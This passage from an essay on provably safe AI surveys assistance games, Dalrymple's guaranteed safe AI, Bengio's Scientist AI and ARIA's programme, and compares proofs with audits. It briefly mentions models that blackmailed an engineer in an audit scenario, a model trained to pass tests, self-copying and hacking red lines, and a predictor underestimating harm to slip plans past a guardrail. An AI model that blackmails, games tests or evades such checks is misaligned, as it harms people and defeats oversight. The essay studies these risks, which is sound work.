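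One of his designs is the assistance game, in which a machine must serve a person's interests but starts out uncertain what they are. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, with equal odds, and only the person knows which. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person switches it off when the action is bad, the average is 5. The machine therefore meets its own objective better by leaving the off switch working. The calculation assumes that the person judges correctly, and Russell lists people's imperfect rationality among the unsolved problems.

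Another design is a formal oracle, a system whose only choice is which valid inference step to take next. It can output only true consequences of the information it receives, so it cannot lie.

Russell thinks "safe" is too vague a property to prove. He wants regulators to define red lines, which are clearly unacceptable acts such as an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross these lines, and computers would run only software that comes with a proof. As a backup, he suggests a detector that nobody can remove, together with an off switch.

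Companies object that nobody can make such high-confidence statements about their systems. Russell answers that they chose a technology that makes such statements impossible. He compares them to an airline that breeds giant birds and then complains that regulators won't certify them. But he conceded that assistance games, which had reached the stage of helping a player in the video game Minecraft, were some distance from replacing ChatGPT. In 2024, his rule would have kept existing products off the market before any substitute was ready.

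### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple's co-authors include Russell, Bengio and Sanjit Seshia, who work on different versions of the same idea. Seshia and colleagues call theirs verified AI, meaning systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Their example is a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. Nobody can formally define every kind of obstacle, so they start by requiring the whole car to keep a minimum distance from other objects, then derive the conditions the network must meet. They regard correct-by-construction design for such systems as promising but in its infancy.

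Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may give a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

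Without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is such a relation, so Bak and Tran needed a model of how the aircraft move to check for collisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is a level 1 world model, a causal model that experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model formally derived from the laws of physics is level 4. Specifications run from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want. Human judgement of a system's behaviour is level 1, and written rules that another AI interprets are level 2. Most tests of language models today fall at level 1 or 2.

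The scheme does not restrict how a developer produces the AI. Much as with a shield, an untrusted network may propose an action, but the verifier must approve it before it is executed.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that theory can achieve what testing cannot. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is suggestive, but engineers also gained better materials over that time, and they still inspect finished bridges.

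### A predictor without goals

Bengio's programme changes what the developer trains. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training a model to imitate people, then rewarding answers that people like, can give it goals that nobody specified. Their alternative, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. It would work in three stages:

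1. Software labels the training text so that most claims become records of who made them. "The minister said the bridge is safe" enters the data as a fact about the minister. Whether the bridge is safe remains a question for the predictor.
2. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Training never rewards it for what its answers cause.
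3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. The predictor estimates the odds of harm with and without the release, and the code withholds the answer if the odds rise too much. If they went from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, for instance, they would roughly double.

The second stage matters because a forecast can cause the event it predicts, such as a bank run. A developer who rewarded published forecasts for coming true might therefore train a system to make them come true. Training on fixed data doesn't reward this, because the forecasts can't change the data.

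Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor could get a harmful plan past the third stage only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that nothing in training favours those few. The argument depends on both conditions holding for a real network, which is uncertain because the errors of a single network can share a cause.

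They specify what the labelling software must achieve but do not supply a complete algorithm. The result also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In September 2026, while the system was still in development, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing capacity.

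### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to turn guaranteed safe AI into working technology. Its programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

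By late 2025, ARIA had abandoned the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expects general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also says that the pace of progress refuted its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

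The programme has largely moved from proving that an AI system is safe to using AI to prove that other software is secure. It now builds tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The original plan came under the competitive pressure described in the fourth premise before its gatekeeper was built.

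ARIA also pays for audits. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists funding for "blue teams" that build verified defences and a "red team" that attacks systems with AI tools. An earlier US programme, HACMS, also combined proof with attacks. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a manned helicopter.

### Writing down what "safe" means

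All these programmes need a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs from the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

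Red lines make the problem smaller, but they do not solve it. A program forbidden to break into other computers might still send a remote server a series of ordinary, permitted requests that trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this never happens, a verifier would need the code of every server the program might contact. It would be easy to prove that a program never contacts other computers, but such a program would be useless for most tasks.

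It is much easier to prove that a program itself behaves as intended on any input. The *Reluplex* proofs and ARIA's cybersecurity projects concern properties of this kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that guaranteeing only some modules of a system still leaves people with less to control themselves.

Ammann expects specifications to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will then have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Part of the ARIA programme therefore develops ways to audit both by showing people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

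### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about a world model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He also takes the limited use of formal methods as evidence that they are hard to apply.

Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and machines. He answers the objection that no procedure can verify every possible program by arguing that developers can design the programs they need so that verification is possible. He thinks AI will make it possible to produce such proofs quickly and with few resources.

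Omohundro's point about design is convincing for software, where languages such as SPARK and Dafny depend on it. His point about physics is less convincing, because engineers choose different approximations for different problems and fit them to measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect physical theory would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

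They propose to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to estimate ε from observations, so this kind of guarantee also depends on testing.

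Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. Seshia and colleagues point out that if a traffic model lets other drivers do almost anything, an accident is always possible and the verifier will reject every car. They suggest combining sets of possible behaviours with probabilities, and using software to identify the assumptions behind a proof and check that they hold while the car is running.

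Learned world models introduce their own errors. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that such a model can predict accurately and still be unsafe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they learn, build their world models in a form that software can verify.

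Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This does not remove Dickson's difficulty, but auditors face it too, because extrapolating from tests assumes that the future will resemble the tests.

### What a guarantee costs in capability

Certified image classifiers trade accuracy for proofs, and restricting a system to parts that people can verify may reduce performance more. *The Singapore Consensus* discusses turning what a model has learned into verified code, and notes that a physicist can usually program a way to steer a rocket, but not the visual processing they use to recognise their mother. Much of what makes neural networks useful is their ability to do tasks of the second kind.

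LawZero argues that its predictor doesn't have to trade accuracy for safety, because the same honesty provides both. Even if that is true of predictions, many customers want systems that act, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover agents built on the predictor. Critics add that frontier systems are advancing so fast, and are so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

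LawZero's answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' models, so that it would not have to compete with them for customers. The predictor would still have to predict the effects of the actions those models propose, which becomes harder as the models become more capable.

### What audits add

Auditors can be independent of a system's builders, who have an interest in its success. Qi and colleagues, for instance, found far fewer correct repairs by GenProg than its developers had reported. Outsiders can also check a proof, since anyone can run a proof checker. But, as Ammann notes, people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use.

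Audits can also reveal properties that nobody had specified, which a verifier that checks a fixed list of properties cannot do. To see that some models would blackmail an engineer, researchers needed a suitable scenario and the ability to recognise blackmail when it happened, but no formal definition of it.

Audits apply to models that people already use, whereas most proposals for guarantees by construction concern systems that do not yet exist. Audits are also needed to check that construction worked, because verifiers can have bugs and even reviewed specifications can have gaps. This counts against Russell's hope that correct construction would make testing unnecessary, and his own proposal keeps a detector as a backup.

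### After a failed audit

An audit can improve the next model as well as the current one if the developer uses its findings to change the next training run. The danger is that the model learns only to pass the test, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on dilemmas like those in its tests. Auditors should therefore describe the kind of failure and release some examples, but keep others for the next round. They should also repeat a broad audit that does not depend on the original finding.

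For tasks such as programming, proofs can be part of the feedback. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests because the proof must cover every case. That holds only if the specification is strong enough.

The research on repair suggests what a developer should have to show before releasing a model that has failed an audit:

1. What caused the failure, or, if the cause is unknown, why the change should work beyond the reported examples.
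2. That the failure no longer occurs, including on related cases the developer has not seen.
3. That every property established for the old model still holds for the new one, with fresh proofs or repeated tests.
4. How much useful behaviour the repair has cost.
5. An upper limit on the remaining failure rate, with the assumptions behind it.

Meeting the fifth requirement can take millions of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million representative tests without a failure. For the most serious harms, testing on that scale may be impractical. If the developer also has no proof, it should restrict or withdraw the model.

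Software security offers a precedent for deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic's new limits are 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, while the limit for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. A programmer can often correct one function in that time, but correcting a language model may require new training and new audits. Restrictions on a model that fails should therefore take effect at once and stay in place until the developer has met the five requirements.
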